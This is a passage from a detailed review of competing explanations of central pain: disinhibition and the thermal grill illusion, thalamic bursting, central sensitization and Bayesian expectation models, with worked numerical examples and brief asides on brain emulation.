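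Craig and Bushnell then subtracted the average firing of the COLD cells from that of the HPC cells. By this measure, the grill was equivalent to a uniform surface at 10°C, well into the painful range. The volunteers did rate the grill about as painful as a surface at 10°C. This is better evidence than the illusion alone, because the model predicted how strong the pain would be. However, the model used the firing of cat neurons to predict human ratings, which assumes that the two species process these signals alike.

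The same group used positron emission tomography (PET) and found that the grill and painful cold activated the same four areas of cortex. Cool or warm bars alone activated the insula and somatosensory areas, but only the combination also activated the anterior cingulate. Craig thought the missing inhibition had unmasked this anterior cingulate activity.

Later researchers have reproduced the illusion many times. In *Thermosensory predictive coding underpins an illusion of pain* (2025), Ehmsen, Nikolova and colleagues tested 267 healthy people, who rated the combined stimulus as much more burning than either temperature alone. But the strength of the effect varies, and *Strong and aversive cold processing and pain facilitation in fibromyalgia patients relates* describes the sensation as often unpleasant but not necessarily painful.

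Researchers still disagree about why the grill hurts. *A Review on Various Topics on the Thermal Grill Illusion* contrasts the disinhibition theory with an addition theory, in which warm and cool signals converge on one pathway and together are strong enough to hurt. Green and colleagues found that the illusion was about as intense as the warm and cool sensations added together, which supports the addition theory. If addition fully explains the illusion, the grill does not involve lost inhibition and does not support Craig's account of central pain.

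*Thermal illusions for thermal displays* describes one form of the addition theory that attributes the pain to wide-dynamic-range neurons, which respond to both gentle and painful stimuli. Craig's recordings count against this form, because the grill did not excite these neurons. The review also describes a newer proposal by Fardo and colleagues, in which the sensation depends on the pattern of activity across a whole population of neurons rather than on any single type.

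Expectation also affects how the grill feels. Ehmsen and colleagues played tones that predicted a warm or a cold stimulus, and occasionally changed the pairing so that participants had to keep relearning it. A confident expectation of cold made the grill feel colder and less warm, but did not reliably change how strong the burning felt. From their full model, they concluded that uncertainty helps make harmless temperatures feel painful. A fixed subtraction in the spinothalamic pathway would not produce this effect, so the disinhibition theory is at best incomplete.

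The illusion also involves healthy people and lasts only as long as the skin touches the bars. *Evidence for Thalamic Involvement in the Thermal Grill Illusion*, a brain-imaging study, found activity in the thalamus, mostly on the side opposite the stimulated skin. It noted similarities with patients who have central pain, but warned that overlapping activity does not make the two conditions equivalent.

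Craig proposed a more direct test, which is to apply the grill to the painful side of a patient with central pain. The cold channel there should already have stopped inhibiting the pain channel, so the warm bars would have no inhibition left to remove. The grill should either produce no illusion or feel like any other painful cold stimulus.

### Whether the loss of cold matches the pain

If the loss of cold signals releases the pain, patients with a greater loss should be more likely to have pain, but the evidence for this is mixed. Craig could cite clinicians who had found that the painful area matched the area of reduced temperature sense more closely than it matched the area of any other deficit. In some patients, reduced temperature sense was the only deficit they found. But Pickering, Thornton and colleagues (2009), in *Analgesia in conjunction with normalisation of thermal sensation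 following deep brain stimulation*, cite a series of patients with central post-stroke pain in whom a dulled sense of cold was not closely associated with pain from cold. They concluded that Craig's hypothesis alone does not explain the pain in every patient.

A study of syringomyelia raises a similar difficulty. In this disease a fluid-filled cavity forms inside the spinal cord and often damages spinothalamic fibres. Only some patients develop central pain, so researchers can compare people with similar damage. Lemos and colleagues report that an imaging study of these patients found no direct relationship between the type of sensory loss and the presence or intensity of neuropathic pain.

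*Why Do Some People With SM Develop Neuropathic Pain?* (2006), a summary by the patient organisation Conquer Chiari of what appears to be the same study, reports that among patients who had only spontaneous pain, those who had lost more temperature sense had stronger burning pain. The relationship was different in patients with allodynia, and it also depended on whether cold or brushing set off the pain. The loss of temperature sense may therefore affect how severe the pain is in one group of patients without determining who develops pain.

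People can also lose some of their sense of temperature without developing central pain, as the pain-free stroke patients of Berati and colleagues did. A defender of disinhibition can reply that these people have too little drive, just as a drive of 8 in the worked example stays below the threshold even with no inhibition. That may be so, but then the size of the drive, not the lost inhibition, separates the patients with pain from those without it.

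### How a thalamic neuron starts to fire in bursts

Thalamic neurons can fire in two ways, and *Interactive Responses of a Thalamic Neuron to Formalin Induced Lasting Pain in Behaving Mice* describes the usual view of both. In tonic firing, which occurs mostly while an animal is awake, the neuron produces single spikes that follow its input fairly closely. In burst firing, which is common in deep anaesthesia and some phases of sleep, it produces clusters of rapid spikes.

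Bursts depend on T-type calcium channels, pores in the neuron's membrane that let calcium in. The loss of input can lead to bursts as follows:

1. Steady excitatory input normally holds the inside of the neuron at about −60 millivolts relative to the outside. At this voltage most T-type channels are inactive and will not open even if the voltage rises.
2. When a lesion removes some of that input, the voltage falls, perhaps to −70 millivolts or lower. Physiologists call this hyperpolarization. Extra inhibition from the reticular nucleus can lower the voltage further.
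3. After roughly a tenth of a second at the lower voltage, the T-type channels recover. They are still closed, but they can now open.
4. A small rise in voltage, from weak input or from the neuron's own currents, opens them. Calcium flows in and raises the voltage further.
5. The higher voltage opens sodium channels, and the neuron fires a rapid cluster of spikes. The T-type channels then inactivate, the voltage falls again and the cycle can repeat.

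A neuron that has lost its input can therefore send strong, regular signals to the cortex. If it belongs to the part of the thalamus that serves the left hand, the cortex receives a signal that appears to come from that hand. Supporters of this view propose that the patient feels this signal as pain. The signal would supply the drive that disinhibition alone lacks.

### Recordings in patients

The neurosurgeon Frederick Lenz and his colleagues have recorded from the thalamus of awake patients during operations to treat pain or movement disorders. *Human Thalamic Somatosensory Nucleus (Ventral Caudal, Vc) as a Locus for Stimulation* (Chien, Korzeniewska and colleagues, 2017), a paper from his group, describes patients with transected spinal cords. Some neurons in their sensory thalamus fired in bursts, in a pattern that suggests hyperpolarization.

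Similar changes follow an amputation. *Neuronal activity in the region of the thalamic principal sensory nucleus* compared the part of the thalamus that represents the stump with other parts in the same patients and with the thalamus of people with movement disorders. Neurons in the stump area fired faster, and bursting neurons were more common there. The comparison within patients rules out general effects of surgery, drugs or anxiety, and shows that bursting increases where input has been lost. It is weaker evidence that bursting causes pain, because amputees often feel pain in the stump or missing limb, where input has also been lost.

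Other surgeons have found bursts nearer the midline. For *Spontaneous neuronal hyperactivity in the medial and intralaminar thalamic nuclei of patients* (1991), Chodakiewitz, Rinaldi and colleagues recorded from ten people with chronic pain after losing input from part of the body. In eight of them, some neurons fired spontaneously in bursts, often rhythmically. *Thalamus and neurogenic pain physiological anatomical and clinical data* (1993) covers 45 patients with pain from nerve or brain damage. Only 2 of the 318 neurons recorded in the medial thalamus responded to stimulation of the body, and half showed calcium bursts.

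The surgeons in the 1993 study then destroyed small parts of the medial thalamus, and 67% of the patients reported that their pain fell by at least half. The most effective lesions were in the central lateral nucleus, which also contained the bursting neurons. This suggests that the bursting tissue contributed to the pain, but placebo responses to brain surgery can be large. Destroying the nucleus might also have reduced pain by interrupting its normal signals, whether or not the bursts mattered.

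### Thalamocortical dysrhythmia

Jeanmonod, Magnin and Morel (1996), in *Low-threshold calcium spike bursts in the human thalamus*, extended the idea beyond pain. They recorded 2,012 neurons in 104 patients who had pain, tinnitus, epilepsy, abnormal movements or certain psychiatric disorders. About 99% of the neurons did not respond to sensation or movement, and 45% of these unresponsive neurons fired in bursts. The researchers suggested that all these conditions share a mechanism, in which a lesion leaves part of the thalamus firing in bursts and the symptom depends on which part.

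In 1999 the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás, with Jeanmonod and others, developed this into a theory called thalamocortical dysrhythmia. The thalamus and cortex excite each other in loops. According to the theory, bursting neurons draw these loops into a slow rhythm of roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second, the theta range. The slow regions of cortex then inhibit their neighbours too little, and this disinhibition makes the neighbours overactive. The slow regions would account for the lost sensation, and the overactive neighbours would account for the pain.

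Recordings of brain waves partly support this view. *Persistent EEG overactivation in the cortical pain matrix of neurogenic pain patients* found more theta and low beta activity (12 to 16 cycles per second) in 16 patients than in 16 healthy people, in several areas associated with pain, including the insula and anterior cingulate. In ten patients undergoing surgery, *High thalamocortical theta coherence in patients with neurogenic pain* found that the link between activity in the central lateral nucleus of the thalamus and activity at the scalp was strongest at a median of 7.7 cycles per second. Surgeons do not put electrodes into the thalamus of healthy people, so it is hard to know how unusual this link is.

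Pickering and colleagues treated a man who had severe pain and numbness on his left side after a stroke. Electrical stimulation deep in his brain reduced both. The lightest touch he could detect on his left forearm fell from 21 grams to 0.6, and his temperature sense became nearly normal. When the stimulation weakened, the pain and the numbness to heat and cold returned. If the stroke had simply destroyed the pathways for these sensations, stimulation could not have restored them. A reversible disturbance in the thalamus would explain the change better. But this was one patient, and the researchers said they could not prove causation.

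### Rats with spinal cord injuries

In rats, researchers can make the lesion themselves and record neurons' activity before and after blocking a suspected mechanism. In 2005 Bryan Hains, Carl Saab and Stephen Waxman bruised rats' spinal cords in the middle of the back. Four weeks later, neurons in the sensory thalamus were making more of a sodium channel called Nav1.3, which is common in developing neurons but scarce in most adult ones. Nav1.3 recovers quickly after each spike, which lets a neuron fire rapidly.

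These thalamic neurons fired more without stimulation, responded more strongly to gentle and painful touch, and kept firing after the touch ended. The researchers then cut the spinal cord above the injury, so that signals from below could no longer reach the brain, and the abnormal firing continued. They also gave the rats short strands of synthetic DNA that blocked production of Nav1.3. The amount of Nav1.3 in the thalamus fell, and the neurons' firing moved back towards normal. The strands went into the fluid around the lower spinal cord and may also have acted there, but the continued firing after the cord was cut is good evidence that the thalamus can sustain the abnormal activity.

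Masri, Keller and colleagues (2009) found a loss of inhibition in rats with spinal cord lesions and signs of central pain. They studied the zona incerta, a strip of mostly inhibitory neurons below the thalamus that normally inhibits the posterior thalamic nucleus. Zona incerta neurons fired less in the injured rats than in sham-operated rats. Neurons in the posterior nucleus fired more, both spontaneously and in response to touch on the hind paw or face. This resembles the release that Head and Holmes proposed, although here the inhibition comes from outside the thalamus.

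Hains and colleagues found the abnormal firing in the ventral posterior thalamus, while Masri and colleagues found no change there that could explain their results. The two groups injured the spinal cord in different ways, which may account for the disagreement. Neither experiment measured how the rats felt. Researchers infer pain in rats mostly from how readily the animals pull away a paw, which can be a spinal reflex.

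### Bursts without pain

The most direct objection to the bursting account comes from patients who have bursts but no pain. Radhakrishnan and colleagues recorded from the lateral thalamus of 91 awake patients. Some had pain disorders, such as phantom limb pain or pain after a stroke, and others had movement disorders, such as Parkinson's disease or essential tremor. They counted the bursting neurons along each electrode's path and did not find significantly more in the patients with pain. If bursts were enough to cause pain, many of the patients with tremor should have had it.

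Supporters of the dysrhythmia theory could answer that patients with movement disorders are a poor comparison, because the theory holds that their symptoms also come from bursts. This reply works better for the motor thalamus than for the sensory thalamus. Chien and colleagues note that patients with essential tremor have no abnormality in their sense of touch, so bursts in their sensory thalamus should be harmless if they occur at all. Supporters need to show that bursts in patients with pain differ in timing, number or exact location from those in other people. The recordings in amputees suggest that location matters, since the bursting neurons were concentrated where input was missing.

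Some animal evidence suggests that bursts reduce pain. Mice bred without Cav3.1, one type of T-type channel, have no bursting in the thalamus. *Involvement of the Cav3.2 T-type calcium channel in thalamic neuron discharge patterns* reports that these mice writhed more than normal in response to pain from the internal organs. If bursts caused pain, the mice should have felt less of it. In *Thalamic Bursts Down-regulate Cortical Theta and Nociceptive Behavior*, LeBlanc, Cross and colleagues (2017) triggered thalamic bursts with light in living animals, and the bursts reduced both theta activity in the cortex and allodynia. The researchers proposed that bursting is an adaptive response to pain, which would reverse the order of events in the dysrhythmia theory.

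By contrast, Wang and Thompson (2008) damaged the spinothalamic tract in rats and found that slices of their thalamus were more likely to burst. Ethosuximide, a drug that blocks T-type channels, stopped this bursting and reduced the animals' allodynia and hyperalgesia. But T-type channels also occur in peripheral nerves and the spinal cord, so the drug may have relieved the pain by acting outside the thalamus. Of these experiments, LeBlanc and colleagues' is the most informative about bursts themselves, because they switched the bursts on directly. But other abnormal firing, such as the raised spontaneous activity that Hains and colleagues found, could still produce the pain.

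There is therefore much better evidence that losing input makes the thalamus fire abnormally than that this firing causes pain. Whether bursts in particular cause pain is in doubt.

### What the view predicts

Disinhibition and abnormal firing lead to different predictions about whether blocking signals from the body would end the pain. In Craig's account, weak signals from cool skin or deep tissue may drive the pain, so blocking them could end it even though the lesion remains. If activity that starts in the thalamus or cortex drives the pain, blocking signals from the body should make no lasting difference. The rats whose thalamic neurons kept firing abnormally after researchers cut the spinal cord fit the second prediction, though that result is about firing rather than pain.

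Whether central pain needs input from the body would also matter for an emulation that includes the thalamus and cortex but has no simulated body. This is an inference, since nobody has observed such a system. If the pain needs that input, the emulation could have a faulty pain pathway that stays inactive because nothing excites it. If neurons deprived of input generate the activity themselves, an accurate model of them would probably do so too, and the missing body could be part of the cause of the pain. Researchers can test in patients whether the damaged circuit produces the pain by itself, for example by anaesthetising the nerves from the painful area. If it does, the pain should persist without any afferent input.

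## The view that the nervous system misreads ordinary signals

A rival account holds that central pain depends on ordinary signals from the body. Healthy skin, muscles and joints constantly send signals to the spinal cord, and these normally do not hurt. On this view, a lesion makes neurons in the pain pathway too responsive, so the same signals could cause pain.

The idea comes from research on burns and other ordinary injuries, through which physiologists discovered central sensitization. Researchers applied it to strokes more recently, and there is less evidence for it there.

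### Woolf's experiment

After a burn, the uninjured skin around the burn also becomes tender. Physiologists call this secondary hyperalgesia, and they disagreed for decades about its cause. *Central sensitization and pain hypersensitivity* (van den Broeke, Hüllemann and Crombez, 2018) describes the two sides. Thomas Lewis thought that nerve branches in the skin carried excitation from the injury to neighbouring nerves. Hardy, Wolff and Goodell argued in 1950 that signals from the injury left neurons in the spinal cord in an excited state. By the early 1980s most researchers favoured a cause in the skin, because recordings had shown that nociceptors become more sensitive after an injury.

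The neuroscientist Clifford Woolf tested this in rats. In *Evidence for a central component of post-injury pain hypersensitivity* (1983), he studied the reflex that pulls a paw away from a painful stimulus by recording from single motor neurons that control a muscle in the hind leg. According to Mendell (2022), in *The Path to Discovery of Windup and Central Sensitization*, Woolf chose motor neurons because they collect signals from many other neurons in the spinal cord, which makes their responses more stable.

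Before any injury, the motor neurons fired only when Woolf applied painful heat or pressure to the toes or paw. He then heated the paw repeatedly until it was mildly inflamed. For several hours afterwards, the motor neurons responded to stimuli over a larger area of skin and to weaker stimuli, and even a light touch could make them fire.

Latremoliere and Woolf (2009), in *Central Sensitization*, describe three tests that counted against explaining all of this by more sensitive nerve endings in the burned skin. Woolf stimulated touch fibres electrically, which bypasses the nerve endings. This had no effect on the motor neurons before the burn but made them fire afterwards. He also numbed the burned area with local anaesthetic, and the motor neurons still responded to the enlarged area of skin. Finally, he stimulated the C fibres of a leg nerve for 20 seconds without injuring the skin, and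 this produced a similar hypersensitivity that lasted for tens of minutes.

These results point to the spinal cord, because the reflex passes through it and the changes did not need an injury in the skin. But motor neurons are at the end of the reflex pathway, so the experiment could not identify which neurons in the cord had changed. Other researchers soon found nearly identical changes in layers I and V of the dorsal horn, and later in the thalamus, the amygdala and the anterior cingulate cortex. Woolf had also measured a reflex rather than pain. He concluded only that the hypersensitivity came partly from the spinal cord and partly from the injured tissue.

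### Wind-up

Central sensitization resembles wind-up, which Lorne Mendell and Patrick Wall reported in 1965. They stimulated a nerve in a cat's leg repeatedly at the same strength and recorded from neurons in the spinal cord. Each stimulus produced an early burst of spikes driven by the fast A fibres and a later burst driven by the slow C fibres. The early burst stayed the same length, but the later one grew longer with each stimulus.

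Wind-up occurred even when the stimuli were three seconds apart, so the effect of each one must have lasted about that long. C fibres release substance P and other peptides as well as glutamate, the main chemical signal between neurons. The peptides cause slow rises in the receiving neuron's voltage that last for seconds. If another signal arrives before the first rise has faded, the two rises add together and the neuron fires for longer.

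Collins and Nulsen found a similar effect in people. Patients reported increasingly intense pain when their C fibres were stimulated repeatedly at similar rates, even when cooling the nerve had blocked the signals from the large A fibres. Researchers now use a version of this test, called temporal summation, in which they repeat a stimulus and check whether the pain grows.

Wind-up usually reaches its maximum in less than a minute and fades soon after stimulation stops. It also requires C fibres to fire in synchrony. Central sensitization requires only a diffuse barrage from nociceptors, lasts much longer, and increases the response to fibres that were not part of the barrage. It can also develop without wind-up.

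### How a neuron becomes more sensitive

Both effects depend on the NMDA receptor, a protein that responds to glutamate. At a neuron's resting voltage, a magnesium ion blocks the receptor's channel even when glutamate is present. The AMPA receptor, which also responds to glutamate, carries the ordinary signal. A single pinch does not dislodge the magnesium, but if many nociceptors fire for tens of seconds, they raise the neuron's voltage for long enough to drive it out. Calcium then flows in through the open NMDA channels.

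The calcium activates enzymes that alter the neuron's receptors and channels. Its glutamate receptors respond more strongly, and more AMPA receptors move to the synapse. Potassium currents that restrain firing weaken, and so does the inhibition the neuron receives. Other enzymes normally reverse these changes within hours, but after inflammation or nerve damage, neurons may also make new proteins that keep them sensitive for much longer.

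There is good evidence that NMDA receptors contribute to sensitization. In animals, drugs that block these receptors prevent sensitization and reverse it once it has started, and deleting the gene for an essential part of the receptor also prevents it. In human volunteers, the NMDA blocker ketamine reduces secondary hyperalgesia, but at doses that can also cause psychosis-like side effects.

### How touch fibres come to drive pain neurons

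Most of the connections onto a dorsal horn neuron are normally too weak to make it fire. Latremoliere and Woolf show a recording from a rat neuron that responded only to painful stimuli. A pinch at either of two points on the skin made it fire, while the same pinch at a third point produced only a small rise in voltage. After experimenters applied mustard oil, an irritant, to a separate patch of skin, weak inputs like the one from the third point became strong enough to make similar neurons fire, and a light brush could also make them fire.

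The mustard oil had not stimulated the synapses that carried the brush signal, yet those synapses now had a stronger effect. Physiologists call this heterosynaptic potentiation. It differs from classic long-term potentiation in the hippocampus, a process linked to memory, in which only the active synapses become stronger.

Touch fibres already have weak connections to pain neurons, and sensitization makes these effective, so the fibres do not have to grow new ones. Removing inhibition can do the same. When experimenters block the inhibitory transmitters GABA and glycine in the spinal cord, animals show pain-like behaviour when just a few hairs are moved. *Beyond the Pain*, a 2026 systematic review, also describes inhibitory signals in layer I becoming excitatory. The sensitization account therefore overlaps with the disinhibition theories, since losing inhibition is one way for a neuron to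 become sensitized.

### A worked example

Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 20 and a slope of 1, so that its output is the amount by which its input exceeds 20. A light touch with an input of 10 produces no output, and a burn with an input of 30 produces an output of 10.

Suppose sensitization lowers the threshold to 5 and raises the slope to 2. The touch now produces 2 × (10 − 5) = 10, as much as the burn did before, which corresponds to allodynia. The burn now produces 2 × (30 − 5) = 50, which corresponds to hyperalgesia. An input of zero still produces zero.

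The neuron also begins to respond to signals that the person would never have noticed. A steady background input of 8, which used to produce no output, now produces an output of 6. The person might call the result spontaneous pain because nothing obvious sets it off, but the neuron is still responding to input.

Latremoliere and Woolf include spontaneous firing among the possible effects of sensitization. In the example, this would be like the threshold falling below zero. With a threshold of −3 and a slope of 2, an input of zero produces an output of 6. A neuron in this state can fire without signals from the body, which makes the sensitization account hard to distinguish from the view that the damaged circuit produces the pain by itself.

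An emulation with these wrong numbers might stay miscalibrated. A living neuron has enzymes that can undo sensitization, but an emulation whose connection strengths cannot change would have no way to recover. This is an inference from animal physiology.

### Capsaicin in human volunteers

Robert LaMotte and colleagues showed that a similar process occurs in people by injecting volunteers' skin with capsaicin, the chemical that makes chilli peppers hot. The injection caused intense pain for some minutes, and three overlapping areas of tenderness then developed around it (Woolf 2010, *Central sensitization*).

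| Area | What hurt more than usual | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Small, close to the injection | Heat | 1 to 2 hours |
| Larger | Light stroking | Several hours |
| Largest, well beyond the injection | Pinprick | Up to 24 hours |

The tenderness to touch and pinprick spread past a tight band that stopped circulation in the skin, so it was probably not caused by capsaicin travelling there. Local anaesthetic given before the injection prevented the tenderness, so it depended on signals reaching the spinal cord.

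In 1992 Torebjörk, LaMotte and a colleague put an electrode into a nerve and stimulated one touch fibre at a time, which the volunteers felt as a harmless touch. After the capsaicin injection, the same stimulation hurt if the fibre served skin inside the tender area, even when the researchers numbed that skin. Since they had stimulated the same fibre in the same way both times, the change was almost certainly in the central nervous system.

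Van den Broeke and colleagues describe recordings that Simone and colleagues made from monkeys' neurons. After a capsaicin injection, spinothalamic neurons responded more strongly to pinpricks around the injection site, but the nociceptors serving the same skin responded no more than before. The spinal cord's output had therefore increased without a change in its input.

Some of the sensitized neurons normally respond to heat and touch as well as to pinpricks, so their sensitization should make all three feel stronger. It is still unclear why several studies found that heat did not hurt more in the area of secondary hyperalgesia.

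### Whether sensitization needs continuing input

Chronic pain can last for decades, while the effects of capsaicin disappear within a day or so. If sensitization is to explain chronic pain, something must therefore maintain it. According to Latremoliere and Woolf, sensitization triggered by a burst of nociceptor activity usually lasts from tens of minutes to several hours without further input. But once it has started, C-fibre activity too weak to have triggered it can keep it going for days.

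When Koltzenburg and Torebjörk applied mustard oil to volunteers' skin, light brushing became painful. The pain depended on continuing low-level signals from C fibres. With capsaicin, touch remained painful without such signals. Whether the pain needs continuing input therefore seems to depend on the type of nociceptor that started the process.

Studies of patients with long-lasting pain also suggest that input matters. In IASP's *A Sore Spot*, Matthias Ringkamp and Srinivasa Raja discuss two studies from 2014. In the first, a nerve block completely relieved the spontaneous pain of all 14 patients with damaged peripheral nerves. The researchers also gave lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, into a vein, which produced a concentration in the blood 8.5 times higher than the block did but had only a small effect on the pain. So the block probably did not work by the drug reaching the brain through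 the blood. The study had no placebo group, though Ringkamp and Raja thought a placebo response was unlikely to explain such complete and rapid relief.

The second study tested 28 people with phantom pain in an amputated leg. Anaesthetic injected near the spine, where the cell bodies of sensory neurons lie, reduced the pain by more than 75% in all but one. Ringkamp and Raja concluded that central changes by themselves may not be enough to cause chronic pain. Some of the same evidence can also support a simpler explanation, that a damaged nerve may fire so much that it would cause pain even if the spinal cord were working normally. These studies show that the pain needed input, but not that central neurons were amplifying that input.

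Woolf also argues that if numbing a sore joint relieves tenderness elsewhere, that does not rule out central sensitization, because signals from the joint may have been maintaining it. Marshall Devor, who worked on the phantom pain study, and Richard Gracely have argued that doctors may do better to treat the source of these signals, even when the spinal cord has changed.

There is some evidence that sensitization can also outlast its cause. In one study, children with chronic arthritis were more sensitive to painful stimuli than other children, even when their disease was inactive and even far from their joints. Woolf took this to suggest that active disease may leave behind a sensitization that sustains itself. This evidence is weak because a joint that seems to have recovered may still send faint signals.

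### The dispute over the term

The IASP defines central sensitization as a stronger response of central nociceptive neurons to normal or subthreshold input. It says researchers should use the term only when they know both the input and the output of the system, which they rarely do in people because they usually cannot record from the neurons. According to van den Broeke and colleagues, the pain researcher Rolf-Detlef Treede argued in 2016 that secondary hyperalgesia after capsaicin was the only example that met this condition.

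Woolf prefers a definition that includes the pain itself: "an amplification of neural signaling within the CNS that elicits pain hypersensitivity". Van den Broeke and colleagues object that this causal link is very hard to establish, because researchers can record the relevant neurons only in animals, which can't report pain. They also warn of circular reasoning, since a doctor could infer central sensitization from a patient's hypersensitivity and then use it to explain that hypersensitivity.

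The IASP's definition is also flawed because it refers only to responsiveness. Some nociceptive neurons inhibit others, so making them more responsive could reduce pain, but the definition would still count this as central sensitization.

Researchers have tried to get around the lack of recordings by testing healthy parts of the body. If someone with a neck injury is also unusually sensitive in the leg, the extra sensitivity cannot come from damaged tissue in the leg. Curatolo (2023), in *Central Sensitization and Pain*, accepts that this suggests a central cause, but notes that inflammatory chemicals in the blood could instead sensitize nociceptors far from the injury, and that some patients may have widespread damage to small nerve fibres. He calls the available tests "surrogate measures of uncertain validity". *Modulation of the N13 component of the somatosensory evoked potentials* (2021)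 notes that researchers still disagree about how to measure central sensitization in the human dorsal horn, in the spinal cord.

The dispute matters most for nociplastic pain, which has no clear injury or lesion behind it. The best-known example is fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain and tenderness. Woolf describes a good deal of evidence that patients with fibromyalgia process pain differently. Repeated stimuli cause increasing pain at lower forces and lower frequencies than in healthy people, and the pain lasts longer. In a study of 85 patients and 40 healthy people, a weaker stimulus was enough to trigger the patients' withdrawal reflex. Small studies have also found that ketamine reduces their pain and tenderness.

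These results show an amplified response but not where the amplification begins. Woolf also cites a study in which anaesthetic injected into the muscles of patients with fibromyalgia suggested that signals from the muscles help maintain their sensitization. Curatolo adds that nobody knows what would cause central sensitization in people who never had a documented injury. The animal experiments all began with a strong signal from the body, so they are a poor model for these cases. He also distinguishes nociplastic pain from central sensitization, because the criteria for nociplastic pain include fatigue, poor sleep and sensitivity to sound, which are not part of the IASP's definition of central sensitization.

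Many clinicians use "central sensitization" much more broadly than the physiologists who introduced the term. *Is the Central Sensitization in Chronic Nonspecific Low Back Pain Structural Phenomenon*, a 2025 review, lists sensitivity to bright light, loud sounds and pesticides among the signs. The Central Sensitization Inventory, a popular questionnaire, has items on anxiety attacks, poor concentration and childhood trauma. By contrast, IASP's *What to call the amplification of nociceptive signals in the CNS* notes that some people would restrict the term to changes in the dorsal horn.

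Lefaucheur (2026), in *The intrinsic reason why the term "central sensitization" should be refined*, argues that the term has become too vague to be informative. He proposes replacing it with three terms: spinal sensitization for changes in the dorsal horn, pain-related brain network sensitization, and psychosocial-related sensitization for the effects of stress and vulnerability. *Prevalence of central sensitisation associated symptoms and associations with treatment outcomes* (2025) describes the role of central sensitization in chronic pain as "theoretical and unproven". That is fair for conditions like fibromyalgia, where the evidence is indirect, but it would be too harsh for the capsaicin experiments, in which researchers recorded the change in monkeys' neurons and measured the matching change in what people felt.

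### From the spinal cord to the brain after a stroke

In Woolf's experiment, a barrage of signals from an injured paw started the sensitization, but a stroke in the thalamus involves no such barrage. Simon Haroutounian and colleagues proposed that neurons in the brain become sensitized after the stroke, so that ordinary signals from the body cause pain. They offered this as an alternative to the theory that disinhibited neurons in the thalamus generate the pain by themselves.

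This view requires the body to supply enough input for the sensitized neurons to amplify, and it probably does. Van den Broeke and colleagues describe recordings from people's nerves in which nociceptors respond to pinpricks that most people find sharp but not painful. Nociceptive signals therefore reach the spinal cord in everyday life without causing pain, and a sensitized brain could respond to them as if they came from an injury.

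The proposal can also explain why the painful area is often partly numb. Take the sensitized neuron from the worked example, with a threshold of 5 and a slope of 2, and suppose that a stroke destroys half the fibres leading to it. A steady background input of 12 falls to 6, which still gives an output of 2. A healthy neuron with a threshold of 20 would not respond even to the full 12. A pathway that carries half its usual signals could still cause constant pain. The patient might fail to notice a light touch because noticing it depends on other neurons, which have lost input without becoming more sensitive.

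If the stroke destroyed every fibre, the neuron's output would be zero. This makes pain below a complete spinal cord injury harder to explain, unless a few fibres survive or the sensitized neurons receive signals from other parts of the body.

An experiment on mice gives the proposal some direct support. Fan, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *The role of spinal neurons targeted by corticospinal neurons*, injected a toxin into the part of the thalamus that relays sensation from the body. From the third day, and for at least three weeks, the mice pulled back the affected paw from a filament that pressed with only about 0.16 grams of force. They did not become more sensitive to heat.

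Fan and colleagues then looked for Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activity, in the part of the cortex that serves the hind leg. The lesion alone had little effect on Fos. But when they pressed the paw with the 0.16-gram filament every ten seconds for 15 minutes, far more neurons contained Fos in mice with lesions than in mice without them. As the sensitization account predicts, the cortex was fairly quiet until a harmless signal arrived.

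Many of the active neurons in the cortex send fibres down to the spinal cord. When Fan and colleagues permanently silenced the spinal neurons that receive these fibres, the hypersensitivity did not develop. Temporarily silencing them in mice that were already hypersensitive reduced both paw withdrawal and the animals' avoidance of a place where researchers had repeatedly touched the paw. Avoidance is better evidence than withdrawal that the touch was unpleasant. However, artificially activating the same spinal neurons caused little hypersensitivity. They seem to be necessary but not sufficient, so the thalamic lesion must also change something else.

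The experiment tested only pain triggered by touch. Many patients with thalamic pain have constant pain, which the mice may not have had. Staining for Fos can also miss low levels of spontaneous firing. Hains and colleagues found that thalamic neurons in injured rats responded more strongly to touch and also fired abnormally without signals from below the injury, so both changes can occur together.

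### What the view predicts

If sensitized neurons are misreading signals from the body, removing those signals should stop the pain, even though the damage to the brain remains. Completely numbing the nerves from a painful hand should therefore end both its constant pain and the pain from touch or cold, until the anaesthetic wears off. Haroutounian's group tested this in eight patients with central post-stroke pain, and the pain disappeared in seven of them.

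Craig's theory can make the same prediction, so a successful nerve block cannot show whether the brain has become more sensitive or has lost a specific source of inhibition.

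## The view that the brain infers pain when signals go missing

Disinhibited pathways and sensitized neurons still need some input to excite them. Some researchers have proposed that losing signals can itself lead to pain. They treat pain as the brain's estimate of how much harm the body is suffering. The brain forms this estimate by weighing its expectations against incoming signals, and it relies more on its expectations when the signals become unreliable. These expectations are states of the nervous system, and the person may not be aware of them.

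### Weighing expectation against signals

Expectations can change how much a stimulus hurts. *A Computational Framework for Understanding the Impact of Prior Experiences* (Ramne and Sensinger, 2024) describes an experiment by Jepma and colleagues in which volunteers learned that one cue signalled stronger heat and another milder heat. The researchers then applied 47°C or 48°C after either cue, and the same temperature hurt more after the cue for stronger heat. *The role of pain expectancy and its confidence in placebo hypoalgesia* (Camerone, Tosi and Romano, 2025) reports that people's confidence in an expectation also helps predict their pain.

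*Controllability changes pain perception by increasing the precision of expectations* models pain ratings with a standard formula for combining two Gaussian estimates. A Gaussian estimate is a bell curve with a best guess at its centre and a variance that measures how uncertain the guess is. If E is the expected pain, P its variance, S the incoming signal and R the signal's variance, then:

estimate = (E/P + S/R) ÷ (1/P + 1/R)

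The formula gives more weight to whichever source is less uncertain. The signal's share of the weight is P/(P + R).

Suppose the expected pain is 5, the signal is 0 because the body is unharmed, and both have a variance of 1. The estimate is (5 + 0) ÷ (1 + 1) = 2.5. If a lesion raises the signal's variance to 9, the estimate becomes 5 ÷ (1 + 1/9) = 4.5. The expectation and the signal are the same, but the pain has nearly doubled because the signal now has little weight. Ramne and Sensinger assume that signals from a healthy body are very reliable, so the table also includes a variance of 0.1.

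| Variance of the signal | Weight on the signal | Pain when the signal is 0 | Pain when the signal is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.5 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 10% | 4.5 | 5.3 |

This view could explain why a hand burns constantly but barely responds to a pin, since raising the signal from 0 to 8 after the lesion adds only 0.8 to the pain. But many patients with central pain respond too strongly to touch or cold, and the formula doesn't explain why unreliable signals would have this effect.

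*A Bayesian model for chronic pain* reproduces allodynia, but partly because its simulated patient starts with a strong expectation of pain, a belief that pain persists and an abnormal association between sensation and pain.

### Where the expectation comes from

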